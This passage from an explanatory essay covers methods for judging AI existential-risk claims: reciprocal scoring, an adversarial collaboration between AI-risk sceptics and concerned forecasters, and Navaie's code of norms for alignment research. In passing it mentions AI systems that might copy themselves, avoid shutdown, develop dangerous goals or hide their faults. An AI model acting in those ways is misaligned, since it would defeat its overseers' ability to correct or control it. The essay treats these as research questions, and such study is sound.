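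*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two partial substitutes for waiting to see what happens. Forecasters can collect early-warning signs that are each closely related to the distant event but not to one another, so that each adds new information. They can also use reciprocal scoring, in which organisers divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. This gives a result within days, even for a question about 2100. But two teams with the same mistaken belief would still score well. The paper therefore proposes also using the method on questions whose answers will become known, to see whether it identifies the people who turn out to be right. A good result would be encouraging, but would not prove that the method works for questions about extinction.

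There is good evidence that public scoring exposes mistakes. The persuasion tournament showed that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, which nobody could have shown from vague statements. There is less evidence that scoring corrects such mistakes, since superforecasters made a similar one in 2025.

### Saying beforehand what would change one's mind

Neal Chase could always find an event that confirmed his prophecy because he chose the event afterwards. People can prevent this by writing down in advance how much each possible result would change their beliefs. Tetlock and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, suggest that rival schools negotiate "reputational bets" of this kind, with scorecards to encourage them to honour the bets.

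The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes the closest thing to a trial in AI safety. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

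| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

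The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but many participants said the project's arguments were not what changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. Both sides agreed that very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about how quickly the world can change, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and whether a long chain of theoretical reasoning can justify a high estimate.

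One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides' estimates, or roughly 5%. Each side can expect the other's estimate to move towards its own, because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Even a crux this clear needs careful wording, because "copying itself" could mean restarting a backup or breaking into a guarded data centre.

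Many of the questions people usually argue about, such as AI's near-term economic effects and most measures of its ability, turned out to be poor cruxes. The great progress in AI since 2023 was therefore unlikely to settle this argument. Another good crux, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers can be sensible, because they may have noticed something new. But if everyone waits for everyone else, the whole group can keep the same view long after the evidence has changed.

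One commenter on the results suggested that the concerned side relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it, while a sceptic can simply point to history. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This commenter added that the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because if they were right they would be among the most important people in history. The sample limits what either can conclude, since it included only 22 people, and the concerned ones came through effective altruism and the staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy.

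Adversarial collaborations have done somewhat better in other sciences. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most found the work harder than usual but thought the results were better. Nobody who had abandoned such a project replied, so the survey probably overstates the method's success. These scholars could also run joint experiments to test their disagreements, which is not possible when the disagreement is about the year 2100.

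The method has been good at locating disagreements about AI risk but has done little to resolve them. It may still do so in 2030, when most of the questions are due to be settled and both groups will have committed in advance to what the answers mean.

### Misses, prestige and paid critics

A forecaster who remembers only successes will become too confident, and so will their readers. The remedy is to publish every prediction before the results come in, then score each one. Rodney Brooks and the "AI 2027" forecasters have done this, so their readers can see errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters who keep such lists become more accurate than those who don't.

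A community that relies on reputation may also accept a weak argument from a famous member or ignore a strong one from a newcomer. Navaie cites a critic named Williams, who warned in 2025 that deference to status in the alignment community could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas". Readers could reduce this deference by breaking an argument into its premises and judging each without regard to who stated it. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, does something similar by sorting the two sides' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgments. This makes an argument easier to check, but readers may still be influenced by the speaker's fame. An experiment could test that by giving reviewers the same essay under a famous name, an unknown name or none.

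Reputation is sometimes worth considering. A superforecaster's record on hundreds of scored questions is a good reason to listen to their next answer to the same kind of question, and a much better reason than their having founded an institute or written a popular essay.

Critics also need money. Checking other people's research is slow, and young researchers who depend on a small circle of funders may hesitate to attack work those funders admire. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims. The support for this proposal comes mostly from other fields, such as psychology and economics, where similar funding has paid for replications. The 39-laboratory study of cognitive dissonance shows how much a large, coordinated check can reveal. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy, to its credit, funded the adversarial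 collaboration, in which 11 sceptics argued against a concern that the funder shared. But a funder who chooses the critics can still avoid those it would find most uncomfortable.

### A code of norms for alignment research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University combined several of these ideas in a code of eight principles for alignment research. Navaie argues that the field needs stricter standards than ordinary AI research because it has to show that something will not happen, even when a system may be hiding its faults. To see whether people could apply the code, Navaie scored eight influential papers on each principle, giving 0 if the practice was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if the paper met the standard. The averages below combine Navaie's separate scores for each research area.

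| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans, and release code and data unless doing so is dangerous | 0.6 |
| Integrity | Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest | 0 |
| Proportional claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports | 1.0 |
| Verification | Have an independent team try to break major safety claims | 0.6 |
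| Stewardship | Keep data and models in a form that others can use | 0.4 |
| Scepticism | Make hostile review routine and reward people who find flaws | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Keep a current list of what is unknown | 0 |
| Epistemic hygiene | Appoint devil's advocates, invite outside audits and label conjecture | Not scored |

Epistemic hygiene (habits and rules that keep a group's beliefs responsive to evidence) is the principle most relevant to self-sustaining belief. It has no score because the scoring guide replaces it with a different eighth principle, whether a paper tells decision-makers how much to rely on the paper. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every research area, but in the paper's own figures it scored 0.75 or higher in three of the four.

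A separate pilot looked for simpler signs of good practice in ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and a second person scored only three of the eight papers in the other exercise. The two scorers agreed on 83% of those scores, so the guide is probably usable, but their agreement does not show that following the code makes research more reliable.

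Navaie calls the code "a well-specified proposal" and not "a validated intervention", and names no journal, funder or laboratory that has adopted it. The last of four planned stages is a trial in which one such organization would apply the rules to some projects and compare the results with those of other projects.

Hostile checks will be difficult to adopt because a laboratory that accepts them alone takes on extra work while its competitors move faster. Navaie proposes that conferences, funders or regulators require the checks of everyone. Organisers would choose by lottery which important claims an outside team must test, so that a laboratory could not steer the team towards its safest results.

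The code sets its strictest requirements for claims that companies use to justify releasing a system. Early conceptual work only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for a new idea, but the same light requirements would apply to most of the essays and scenarios that have spread expectations of superintelligence. An essay could meet them all, and readers could still go on believing its conjectures for another twenty years.
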